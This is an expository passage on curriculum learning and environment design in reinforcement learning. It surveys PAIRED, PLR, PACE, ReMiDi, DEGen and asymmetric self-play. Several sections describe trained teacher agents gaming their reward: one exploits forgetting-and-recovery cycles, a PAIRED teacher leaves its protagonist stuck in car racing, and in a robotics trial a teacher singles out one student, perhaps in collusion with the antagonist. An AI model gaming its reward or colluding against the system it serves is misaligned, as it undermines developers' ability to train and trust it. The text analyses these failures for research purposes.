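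A version that counted change in either direction had no such cycles. It reached 82 items, while the gains-only version reached 79. Each version ran only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, so the cycles are stronger evidence than the small difference in items.

Absolute change gives the highest reward to a cycle in the table, yet it prevents cycles in Minecraft because the curriculum there follows a fixed rule. When the student's score on a task falls, the rule sends the student back to that task, which stops the fall. A teacher trained to maximize absolute change would have a reason to let scores fall, since it would earn reward for both the loss and the recovery.

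No one seems to have reported a trained teacher that learned to run such a cycle for reward. This isn't very reassuring, because few teachers have been trained in a way that would let them learn one. Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, explain that a teacher typically gets a few tens of thousands of interactions with a student, while training a policy for robot control takes tens of millions or more. Most researchers have therefore used one-step bandits. The teacher of Lewandowski and colleagues received credit over a student's whole training, but it measured progress on one fixed target task, so such a cycle would earn nothing.

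MBeDED, from *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023), may be the method most exposed to the problem. A trained teacher generates its levels. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes MBeDED's measure of a level's value as the student's return on that level after an update minus its return before, which is the first row of the table. Whether a teacher could exploit this in practice depends on how much its levels interfere with one another and how far ahead its credit assignment extends.

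Scoring every task after every lesson would close the loophole. It would also credit a lesson for helping with other tasks, as when Speckmann and Eimer found that practice at unlocking a door helped with a task that involved finding the key. The drawback is that each score in reinforcement learning requires fresh attempts. Matiisen and colleagues scored every task in the addition experiment, where testing took little compute, but not in Minecraft.

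A signed total can still hide a loss on one task. If A gains 0.3 and B loses 0.1, the total is 0.2, the same as if both had gained 0.1. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty for uneven progress, equal to the spread of the changes divided by their average. The penalty is zero when both tasks gain 0.1 and about 2.8 in the uneven case, before it is multiplied by a weight the developer chooses. In the two-task cycle, the average change is zero, so the formula taken literally gives an infinite penalty.

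### Signals from inside the student

A teacher can look at what training does inside the network instead of testing the student again. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared a range of such signals, with a bandit as the teacher and networks that learned to predict sequences as the students. The simplest signal, prediction gain, is the drop in the network's error on an example after training on it. A version that takes less computation skips the second measurement and uses the squared length of the gradient. Other signals measure how much the network's complexity grows, on the theory that a network should store more only when it has found a pattern worth storing.

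In one test, the network had to repeat a sequence a given number of times, with 169 combinations of length and repeats. With the best complexity signal, it mastered the hardest combination about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. On 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories, prediction gain helped most, but most signals did only as well as uniform sampling or worse. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its gradients, so uniform sampling already produces a sort of curriculum.

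With language models, a signal meant to measure the size of an update can turn out to measure difficulty. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewards a bandit teacher with the average absolute advantage. An answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, and it determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer. With GRPO and answers that are simply right or wrong, a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1 − p)). *Actor-Curator* (2026) works out the average size:

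p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This depends only on the solve rate and peaks at one half, so the teacher is back to choosing problems of middling difficulty.

PACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, measures the change in the student's parameters directly. Let J(θ, l) be the student's expected return on level l, and suppose that training takes one small step of size α in the direction that raises this return fastest:

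θ_new − θ_old = α∇J(θ_old, l)

For a small enough step, the improvement on the level is roughly the gradient multiplied by the step:

ΔJ(l) ≈ ∇J(θ_old, l) · (θ_new − θ_old)

The first equation also tells us that the gradient is the step divided by α. Substituting this gives

ΔJ(l) ≈ (1/α)‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

The squared length of the parameter change, divided by the step size α, therefore estimates how much the student improved. If α is 0.01 and the gradient has two components, 3 and 4, the parameters move by 0.03 and 0.04. The squared length of that move is 0.0025, so the predicted improvement is 0.25. This estimate equals α times the squared length of the gradient, which Graves and colleagues tried nine years earlier.

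PACE has no trained teacher. A random generator supplies levels, the student attempts each one, and the algorithm scores the level by how far a provisional update would move the student's parameters. It keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring levels and draws most of the training from them. Because the provisional update is never applied to the student, PACE could also rank levels for a frozen student. Its score therefore belongs with difficulty and regret under the previous section's test, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as a measure of realized learning progress.

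Students trained on mazes of 15 × 15 squares for about 246 million steps and were tested on 12 mazes designed by people. PACE's students solved 82.8% on average. The next best method was prioritized level replay (PLR), which favours levels where the student's predictions of its own return are furthest off. Its students solved 70.1%, and students trained on random levels solved 59.9%. The average of the middle half of the results was 0.964 for PACE and 0.808 for PLR, and the average shortfall from a perfect score was 0.172 for PACE and 0.299 for PLR. PACE's students also solved 72.3% of much larger mazes, 51 squares across. On one layout with 16 rooms, however, they reached 72.8%, while a variant of PLR reached 97.2%.

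In Craftax, a survival game with many floors and enemies, PACE's students earned an average reward of 31.2 over 20 test levels after a billion steps of training. Students trained on random levels came second with 27.7, ahead of those trained with the other, more elaborate methods. PACE's summary figures for Craftax differ between the main text, which gives a middle-half average of 0.694 and a shortfall of 0.341, and an appendix table, which gives 0.750 and 0.268. PACE ranks first in both.

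These are good results, but Yuan and colleagues chose PACE's settings by its performance on the same levels they used for the final test, which probably inflates its scores. They also left MBeDED out of the comparison because its trained teacher needs much more computation. Including it would have been the natural way to check whether parameter change tracks improvement, since MBeDED measures improvement by running the student again.

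### From "changed" to "improved"

Yuan and colleagues say that their derivation is idealized. In the experiments, each update makes five passes over the data and limits the length of the gradient, so the change in parameters is not one plain gradient step. Two problems would remain even if the derivation held exactly.

PACE's score does not subtract what the student forgets. The two-task student can be reduced to a single parameter θ, with a score of 0.5 + θ on A and 0.5 − θ on B. θ starts at −0.1, and the step size is 0.2. Practising A raises θ by 0.2, so PACE's score, the squared change in θ divided by the step size, is 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2. Practising B then lowers θ by 0.2, and the score is 0.2 again. Over ten alternating steps the scores add up to 2.0, the same as the total gain on the practised tasks, but θ ends where it started and the student is no better at either task.

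The derivation is correct for the level in question, which each step does improve by 0.2, but it doesn't cover any other level. To first order, a lesson changes the student's overall performance by α times the dot product of two gradients, one for the lesson and one for everything the developer cares about. A larger update therefore helps more when the gradients point the same way and does more damage when they point in opposite directions. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses the angle between two such gradients as the teacher's reward and ignores their length. PACE instead deals with forgetting when it chooses levels, by occasionally returning to those it hasn't used for a while. This probably helps, but a level's score still doesn't measure what the student lost on other levels.

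The other problem is noise. A student never has the true gradient of a level, only an estimate g from a limited number of attempts. Graves and colleagues show what this does to the squared length:

α · E‖g‖² = α · ‖E g‖² + α · Var(g)

E stands for the average over possible samples. The first term on the right is the true expected progress, and the second is the variance of the gradient, which is never negative. Suppose half the samples from a level would push a parameter up by 0.1 and half would push it down by 0.1. The student makes no progress on average, but every update has a squared size of 0.01, so the level looks useful each time. If two levels teach equally well, the noisier one gets a higher score.

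Yuan and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that their score is steadier than the difference between two measured returns, but a steady score can still be consistently too high. Graves and colleagues trained on one example and measured the improvement on a fresh one from the same task, which removes this bias but makes the signal noisier.

How much the bias matters seems to depend on the task. When the network had to repeat sequences, the squared gradient did much worse than uniform sampling, which Graves and colleagues blame on the approximation behind that signal. Ordinary prediction gain has a similar bias, yet it was their most consistent signal for networks trained in the usual way. Campbell and Yoon's results are just as hard to interpret. One of their rewards averages the sizes of the student's individual gradients, so steps that undo each other still count, while the other adds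 the gradients first, so those steps cancel. The first did better with the simulated hand, even though it sounds like the worse measure of learning. Campbell and Yoon suspect that its student's small early gradients pointed in better directions.

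## Regret as the environment designer's reward

A teacher rewarded for a student's low score can earn the most by walling off the goal. Researchers call such a teacher a minimax adversary because it tries to minimize the return that the student tries to maximize. Once the goal is out of reach, nothing the student learns can reduce the teacher's reward. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen in mazes and much the same with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The teacher applied extra forces to the robot's joints, limited at first to a tenth of the robot's own strength. Over 300 rounds of training, the limit rose to the robot's full strength, after which the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there.

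Regret removes this incentive. On an impossible level, the best achievable return is as low as the student's, so regret, the difference between them, is zero. Nobody knows the best achievable return on a maze the teacher has just built, so PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it by training a second student.

### Three learners and one gap

PAIRED's teacher, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, builds mazes for two students, the protagonist and the antagonist. The developer wants a capable protagonist, and the antagonist is there to provide a score for comparison. One round goes as follows:

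1. The teacher starts with an empty grid of 13 × 13 squares. It places the student's starting square, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
2. Both students attempt the finished maze several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

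The students can also train on their ordinary maze returns. Neither student can affect the other's return on a given maze, so the same behaviour is best either way. The table compares three possible teacher rewards on four levels, where p is the protagonist's solve rate.

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Reward for a low score | PAIRED's reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
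| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

PAIRED's teacher gets the most reward from the short maze. A teacher rewarded for low scores gets the same reward from three of the levels, but only the walled-off one will still give that much after the protagonist has learned. With only one student, the teacher can't distinguish a maze the student has never solved from one that nobody can solve. The last column shows how adding the antagonist separates the two.

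Dennis and colleagues argue that regret leads the teacher to the easiest task that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. When the protagonist learns that task, the teacher has to find a slightly harder one, which produces a curriculum. This argument assumes that faster solutions earn higher returns. In the maze, a student that reaches the goal after M of its T allowed steps gets a return of 1 − 0.9M/T. With 250 steps allowed, reaching the goal in about 56 steps gives a return of 0.8, and taking about 139 steps gives 0.5. If every success gave a return of 1, short and long mazes that only the antagonist solved would both have a regret of 1, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer the easier one.

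The argument also assumes that the protagonist receives the same reward for failing in every environment. If it received 0.4 for getting partway through the short maze, the regret there would drop to 0.4 and the teacher would choose the long maze.

Comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average has a side effect. Suppose the two students are equally good, every success pays 1, and the antagonist gets two attempts. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so the teacher's expected reward is

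1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

So even when the two students are identical, the teacher gets the familiar reward for setting mazes of medium difficulty. More attempts shift the peak reward towards harder mazes, and with four attempts it occurs at a solve rate of about 37%.

### What the equilibrium theorem needs

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the protagonist ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret. In other words, no other policy has a lower regret on its own worst level. The proof has three premises:

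1. The three learners are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could do better by changing its behaviour alone.
2. The teacher and the antagonist could not do better by changing together either.
3. Whatever the teacher and the antagonist gain, the protagonist loses.

Under the second premise, the antagonist plays the teacher's maze perfectly, since otherwise the pair could widen the gap. The gap therefore equals the true regret, and the maze is one where that regret is highest. The teacher and the antagonist then count as a single player whose interests are opposed to the protagonist's. At equilibrium, the protagonist's policy is the one that does best against the worst the other side can do.

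The theorem fails without the second premise. Suppose that neither student ever moves and the teacher always walls off the goal. If only the teacher changes, switching to an open maze, both students still score zero. If only the antagonist changes, learning to walk, it still can't reach the goal. No learner gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist is useless. Without the second premise, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is also true of two students that never move.

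The first premise is the least secure in practice, because nothing guarantees that three learners training at once will reach an equilibrium. On the second premise, Dennis and colleagues tried variants that broke the alliance between teacher and antagonist, such as one that made whichever student was currently doing better the antagonist. These variants produced simpler mazes and weaker students. But the alliance can also cause problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a robotics trial in which the teacher seemed to tell the students apart and pushed the protagonist harder.

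A second theorem gives a reason to minimize worst-case regret. Suppose that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and that some policy succeeds on every solvable level. If the reward gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group, then any policy that minimizes worst-case regret also succeeds on every solvable level. This is because failing a solvable level gives a regret at least as large as the gap, while the always-successful policy's regret on such a level is at most the spread among successes.

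The maze reward does not meet this condition. Rewards for success range from 0.1 to 1, a spread of 0.9, while failure gets 0, so the gap between failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. If a maze is so long that perfect play earns 0.2, the regret from failing it is at most 0.2, and a student might have higher regret from solving another maze slowly. The speed bonus supports the argument about the easiest task, but it is too large for this guarantee. A smaller bonus would allow both. For example, if rewards for success ranged from 0.6 to 1, the spread would be 0.4 and the gap 0.6.

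The guarantee also covers only policies that always get the same result on a given level. In an example from the paper, one policy scores 75 on all five levels, while five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with each failing a different level. The steady policy is preferred because its worst-case regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others. But a student that picks one of the other five at random averages 80 on every level, so its worst-case regret is only 20, even though it fails one time in five.

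### How well PAIRED's students did

In the original experiments, the teacher's mazes began with short paths and few blocks and slowly became more complex. The students were then tested on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for students of a minimax teacher. Students trained on random mazes solved neither. Each percentage is based on 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained students. With the hopping robot, PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible, and its students coped better with changes in mass and friction.

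The result depended heavily on how the teacher built its mazes. In another version, the teacher went through all 169 squares in order and chose what to put on each. Its students solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained teacher working square by square produces mostly impossible mazes. Both students score zero on an impossible maze, so the teacher's reward is zero too. This avoids rewarding impossible mazes, but a teacher that builds nothing else gets no signal about how to improve.

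A later comparison, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), was less favourable to PAIRED. The original experiments had allowed 25 blocks in random mazes but 50 in PAIRED's. When both had 50, random mazes produced better students. With 25 blocks for every method and 250 million training steps, the average return on eight types of test maze was 0.4 for random mazes, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the minimax teacher. PAIRED is slow, and its original students had trained for 3 billion steps, so this trial was short. In a car-racing game, however, PAIRED's tracks became simpler as training went on.

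### Regret that no student can remove

Even a teacher with access to the exact regret of every level could hold a student back. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the student can't see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong end gives −1. If the student goes left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. The best it can do is choose q = 1/2, which leaves a regret of 1 on both levels.

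Suppose the teacher can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. The regret on these never exceeds 0.9, so the teacher keeps choosing T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The student has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes and never practises the ordinary ones. The objective can't correct this, because a student that solves every ordinary maze has the same worst-case regret, 1, as a student that solves none.

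In the maze with the random door, which misled a teacher rewarded by p(1 − p), no policy can open the door more than half the time, so a student that succeeds half the time has no regret. In the T-maze, regret compares the student with a policy made for that one level, which turns the right way every time. Regret therefore handles chance within a level, but not differences between levels that the student can't see. PAIRED's practical estimate of regret doesn't handle even chance within a level. Over several attempts at the random door, the antagonist's best return will probably be 1 while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the teacher earns about 0.5 for a maze from which the student can learn nothing.

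In one experiment, Beukman and colleagues had a student choose among 64 levers, one of which was correct. The teacher could reveal the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. A student that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, but its regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is revealed. A teacher that selected levels by exact regret almost always hid the answer, and its student failed even when it could see which lever to pull.

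Their remedy, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in stages:

1. The teacher and the student train as usual until the worst-case regret has stopped falling, or in practice for a fixed number of steps.
2. The algorithm freezes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels used so far, and takes those levels away from the teacher.
3. The teacher looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the student learns only in situations it could not have met before.
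4. The last two steps repeat.

At equilibrium, each new stage of ReMiDi leaves the student's regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't raise its worst regret on the remaining levels. In a test with levers, ReMiDi's student guessed as well as anyone when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was revealed. In a robotics test, the teacher could set the student either a walking task or a task of guessing an arbitrary hidden action for a large reward or penalty. A simulated four-legged robot scored 257 at walking when trained with ReMiDi and −50 when the teacher selected tasks by regret alone.

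ReMiDi requires a way to tell whether the student's current situation could have occurred on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their experiments, but that would not be possible in many environments. They also designed these tests to contain regret that can't be removed, and they acknowledge that such regret had rarely caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because existing methods measure regret so imperfectly.

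### Estimating regret with one student

Most methods after PAIRED drop both the antagonist and the trained teacher. Prioritized level replay (PLR) has a random generator, a store of levels and a rule for scoring them. In some rounds it draws a new level, has the student attempt it and keeps it if its score is high enough. In the others it trains the student on a stored level, favouring levels with high scores and levels it has not used recently. ACCEL adds a third step. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this step as randomly editing levels the student has just trained on and scoring the results. A useful maze can then become more complex a few walls at a time.

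The original PLR trained the student on newly drawn levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues analysed this as a game with two teachers, one that chooses a share s of the training levels to maximize regret and one that picks the rest at random. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − s) of the best possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and each teacher chooses half the levels, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. If the student trains only on replayed levels, s is 1 and the margin is zero.

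Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped the student from learning on new random levels, which halved its updates. In the comparison where PAIRED averaged 0.2, the original PLR averaged 0.5 and this robust version averaged 0.6. With as many updates as the original, the robust version reached 0.7.

The guarantee assumes that the scores measure regret, and without an antagonist they have to come from the student itself. Alongside its policy, the student learns a prediction V(s) of the return it will get from situation s. The surprise at step t is

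δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is positive when things turn out better than predicted. One common score, positive value loss, adds up the later surprises from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the T steps of an attempt:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, makes later surprises count for less. The other common score, maximum Monte Carlo, uses the highest return R_max that the student has ever had on the level:

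MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Both scores depend on the return the student predicts, as a simple case shows. Suppose the student succeeds with probability p, the return is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, γ and λ are 1, and the student predicts the same return v throughout an attempt. Positive value loss then averages p(0.9 − v), and MaxMC is R_max − v. If the prediction is accurate, v equals 0.9p. Positive value loss is then 0.9p(1 − p), which is proportional to the learnability score, and MaxMC equals the true regret, 0.9(1 − p), if the student has solved the maze at least once.

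But a student that sees only a few squares may not know what kind of maze it is in. Suppose it predicts 0.5 everywhere.

| Maze | Solve rate | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Positive value loss now rises in proportion to the solve rate, and MaxMC gives a half-learned maze the same score as a mastered one. Both measures therefore give their highest score to a mastered maze, where the student has no regret.

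### Scores that follow success

Rutherford and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained student, a simulated robot that navigates by laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over the range of solve rates. MaxMC did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with the solve rate itself. Positive value loss was weakly related to p(1 − p), but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. As in the example above, they blame poor predictions of return, which is hard to predict when the student sees little of its surroundings.

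These correlations come from one student in one environment, and the MaxMC correlation is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The training results are better evidence. Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret in that case. This did as well as their own method of selecting by p(1 − p), and better than PLR and ACCEL with the usual estimates. It did badly when they included impossible levels, because those have the highest 1 − p. So regret seems to be a good guide for choosing levels when it can be measured, and the problem is that the usual methods estimate it poorly.

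Their own method tests 5,000 random levels at a time, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and draws half of the training levels from them. They compared methods by generating 10,000 solvable levels and measuring each student on the ones where it did worst. Selection by p(1 − p) beat the existing methods in all three environments where they ran this test, though most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed mazes. In a fourth environment, with several robots on one map, it also beat them on both hand-designed maps and 100 random ones.

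Later work has tried to improve the estimates of regret. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) argue that positive value loss covers only part of regret, because a student may also mispredict the effects of its actions. They train a model to predict the next observation and add its error to the score. They also favour levels if training on them is followed by a drop in the estimated difficulty of other levels. With the same number of updates, TRACED's students solved 22% more of the test mazes than ACCEL's, using about 6% more computing time. In random environments, the added error could mislead the selection of levels, much as prediction error misled the first curious controllers.

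Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object that positive value loss looks for the wrong kind of surprise. Levels that turn out better than expected are unlikely to be the hard ones. Their score, maximized negative advantage (MNA), looks for missed opportunities instead. Over a stretch of n steps, it takes the highest return that seemed within reach at any point and subtracts the return expected at the end:

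G⁽ⁿ⁾ = max over j from 0 to n of [rewards up to step j + γʲV(sⱼ)] − [rewards up to step n + γⁿV(sₙ)]

Suppose the student predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.8 when it sees the goal, and 0.2 after a wrong turn. With no rewards on the way and γ = 1, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Positive value loss over the same stretch, with λ = 1, is zero. The full score averages G over stretches of different lengths and over the whole attempt.

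An overoptimistic prediction could make the student appear to be underperforming on an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. As a result, MNA also excludes solvable levels that the student has not yet solved, which are the levels PAIRED's antagonist was meant to find.

### Trained teachers against selection rules

Mead and colleagues also used MNA to reward a new trained teacher, DEGen, which builds the maze while the student explores it. Whenever unbuilt squares come into the student's view, the teacher fills them in, and then the student moves. The teacher gets part of its reward after each step, which makes it easier to work out how each wall affected the reward. The teacher also doesn't have to fill in squares the student never sees.

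The table gives solve rates on hand-designed test mazes, averaged over eight runs. In the second and third columns, the student has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and the sizes given are those of the training mazes.

| Source of levels | Ordinary, 13 × 13 | With key, 13 × 13 | With key, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 0.76 | 0.52 | – |
| Selection by p(1 − p) | 0.88 | 0.68 | – |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – |
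| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Trained teacher, whole maze built in advance | 0.34 | 0.08 | – |
| DEGen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The trained teacher that built whole mazes in advance did far worse than random mazes, although it had the same MNA reward as DEGen. Mead and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its mazes and the difficulty of assigning credit. On small mazes, DEGen did only slightly better than the best selection rules, and with keys at 17 × 17 it scored about the same as PLR (0.78 against 0.77). It had a large advantage only at 21 × 21, where random placement seldom puts a locked door across the only route, so a selection rule has few useful mazes to choose from.

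Mead and colleagues gave every method the same number of student updates, but DEGen needed about 26 hours for the ordinary mazes and PLR about 7. In 26 hours, PLR could have given its student nearly four times as many updates, which might have narrowed the gap. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, DEGen finished close behind ACCEL with the older MaxMC score. ACCEL's random edits suit Sokoban because adding one box and one storage place makes a level a little harder.

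Selection rules are therefore still the sensible default when random generation produces enough useful levels. Training a teacher is worthwhile when such levels are rare, as long as the teacher gets frequent feedback. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, however, the teacher gets feedback on each decision only after a full stretch of student training.

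A language model that has not been trained as a teacher can also supply levels that random generation would not find. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model wrote levels for the survival game Craftax as computer programs. A fixed rule used the student's p(1 − p) to pick earlier levels for the model to build on. Students earned a 17% higher average return than those trained with the strongest competing method.

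The solve rate was misleading when students ignored a level's goal and collected the game's easy rewards instead, because a level that no student attempts has the same low solve rate as one that is too hard. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus reward for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's recent average return in the full game.

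## Teachers that profit from a student's failure

PAIRED rewards the teacher with the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so the teacher gains as much when the protagonist gets worse as when the antagonist gets better. Its designers expected this to be harmless, because the protagonist trains on the levels it fails and should soon catch up. Researchers have since described two cases in which the protagonist didn't catch up.

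### A driver that never caught up

In the car-racing game that Mediratta and colleagues used, the teacher places 12 points on a 10 × 10 grid, one at a time, and the game joins them into a closed track. The student sees the track from above. It earns reward for every new piece of road it drives over and loses some for every time step.

Early in training, PAIRED's teacher found tracks on which the protagonist did much worse than the antagonist. The protagonist's average return then stayed below the antagonist's for the rest of training. After about 2 million steps the tracks became far simpler, and the antagonist kept doing well. After 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track, although the antagonist had learned to with the same algorithm and tracks.

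The protagonists did poorly on average, not just in one run. Mediratta and colleagues tested ten of them on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. Their average return was 26, and it was negative on nine of the tracks. Students trained with the robust version of PLR, which has no trained teacher, averaged 531.

The teacher moved to easy tracks and kept earning reward while the protagonist learned nothing. This looks like sabotage, but it wasn't planned, because planned sabotage requires all three premises about credit and the last one fails here. The teacher's episode ends with each track, so a track that leaves the protagonist weak gets no credit for the gap on the next one.

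A simpler explanation involves only immediate reward, though this is an inference from the set-up, and Mediratta and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 on a round track and 0.6 on a winding one, while the protagonist scores 0.1 on both. The teacher's reward is the gap between their scores, which is 0.8 on the round track and 0.5 on the winding one, so the teacher builds round tracks. The theory of regret predicts this choice, since the round track is the easiest task that the protagonist fails. If the protagonist then learned to drive it, the gap would close and winding tracks would give the teacher a higher reward, but the round track remains the best choice as long as the protagonist is stuck.

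On this account, the teacher behaved as designed, and the curriculum failed because the student did not respond to practice as the design assumed. Mediratta and colleagues describe this as an exploration problem, in which the protagonist doesn't find good driving by chance often enough to learn from it. They also blame the order of the early tracks.

Longer-range effects remain possible, but PAIRED's teacher trains by policy gradient, and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, stayed short-sighted when it had no outer loop. If immediate reward explains the collapse, shortening the teacher's horizon can't prevent it, because the horizon is already a single track. A fix would have to change either the teacher's immediate reward or how well the protagonist learns.

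### Different forces for different students

*AI Finds A Way* describes the second case, a robotics trial that PAIRED's creators had not published. The teacher changed the resistance of a robot's joint while the student was trying to move, rather than designing a complete level beforehand. It appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist than to the antagonist. Training the students this way did not work.

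This invalidates the comparison PAIRED depends on. Suppose both students score 0.9 when the joint moves freely and 0.1 when it is stiff. If both face the same joint, free or stiff, the gap is zero. If the antagonist gets the free joint and the protagonist the stiff one, the gap is 0.8, even though the students are equally good. The protagonist can't close this gap by becoming as skilled as the antagonist, and if the forces are strong enough, it can't close the gap at all. The teacher is then a minimax adversary again, at least towards one of the students.

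*AI Finds A Way* offers two guesses about how the teacher told the students apart. One is that the students had begun to move differently, so the robot's current position and motion were enough to suggest which student was in control. The teacher could then learn to apply more force in the states the protagonist tended to visit. The other is that the antagonist helped by learning to return to states the teacher could recognise. That would be collusion in the full sense, since both train to widen the gap. The researchers did not establish either mechanism, and the account gives no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the racing results.

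Under either guess, the teacher doesn't need to plan for the student's future, because stronger forces lower the protagonist's return in the same episode and the teacher is rewarded when it ends. The teacher can't lower the protagonist's return this way in mazes and car racing, because both students get the same finished level. A designer could probably prevent it in robotics too, by making the teacher fix the whole schedule of forces before either student starts.

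### When the teacher has to go first

An older approach prevents impossible tasks by making the teacher carry out each task itself. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call the teacher Alice and the student Bob. The two have separate parameters but take turns controlling the same simulated body. The teacher acts and then stops. In one version, the environment resets and the student has to reach the state where the teacher stopped. In the other, there is no reset and the student has to undo what the teacher did.

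If the teacher takes t_T steps and the student t_S, the rewards are

student: −c · t_S

teacher: c · max(0, t_S − t_T)

where c only sets the scale. The whole episode has a limit of t_max steps, and a student that fails counts as having used all the steps that were left. The table shows what the teacher earns when the limit is 80 steps, as it was in one of the mazes, and c is 1.

| Task | Teacher's steps | Student's steps | Teacher's reward |
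|---|---|---|---|
| Student keeps pace | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Student is slow | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Short task, student fails | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Long task, student fails | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The teacher gets the most reward when the student fails, but that reward shrinks as the demonstration gets longer, and it is zero if the demonstration takes half the episode. The teacher therefore does best by choosing the shortest task that the student can't do.

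Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple world this game ends with a student that can get from any state to any other by the quickest route. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that moves involve no chance, that the environment resets or is perfectly reversible, and that the starting states cover the whole world. In a Nash equilibrium the teacher must earn zero, because a positive reward would mean the student was slower than necessary on some task and could improve. The student must also be as fast as possible on tasks the teacher never sets, because otherwise the teacher could gain by setting one on which the student is slow.

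The argument assumes that the teacher can switch to any task that would earn it more reward. In practice, training changes a policy in small steps and can't reinforce a task that the teacher never tries, so the student may become quick only at the tasks it happens to get. One experiment used a simulated worm with two joints, swimming in a thick liquid. The teacher mostly taught the student to move in one direction, when ideally it would have taught it to swim from anywhere to anywhere. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that the teacher is rewarded for finding the single hardest task and has no incentive to cover the rest. They suggest using several teachers and keeping their policies different.

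A teacher can also get reward from a student with nothing left to learn. Suppose that dropping a ball from a ledge takes one step and putting it back takes at least 20. In the version where the student undoes the teacher's actions, the teacher gets a reward of at least 19 for every drop, even with a perfect student, and has no reason to do anything else. In the reset version, a perfect student never needs more steps than the teacher did, so the teacher no longer gets this reward.

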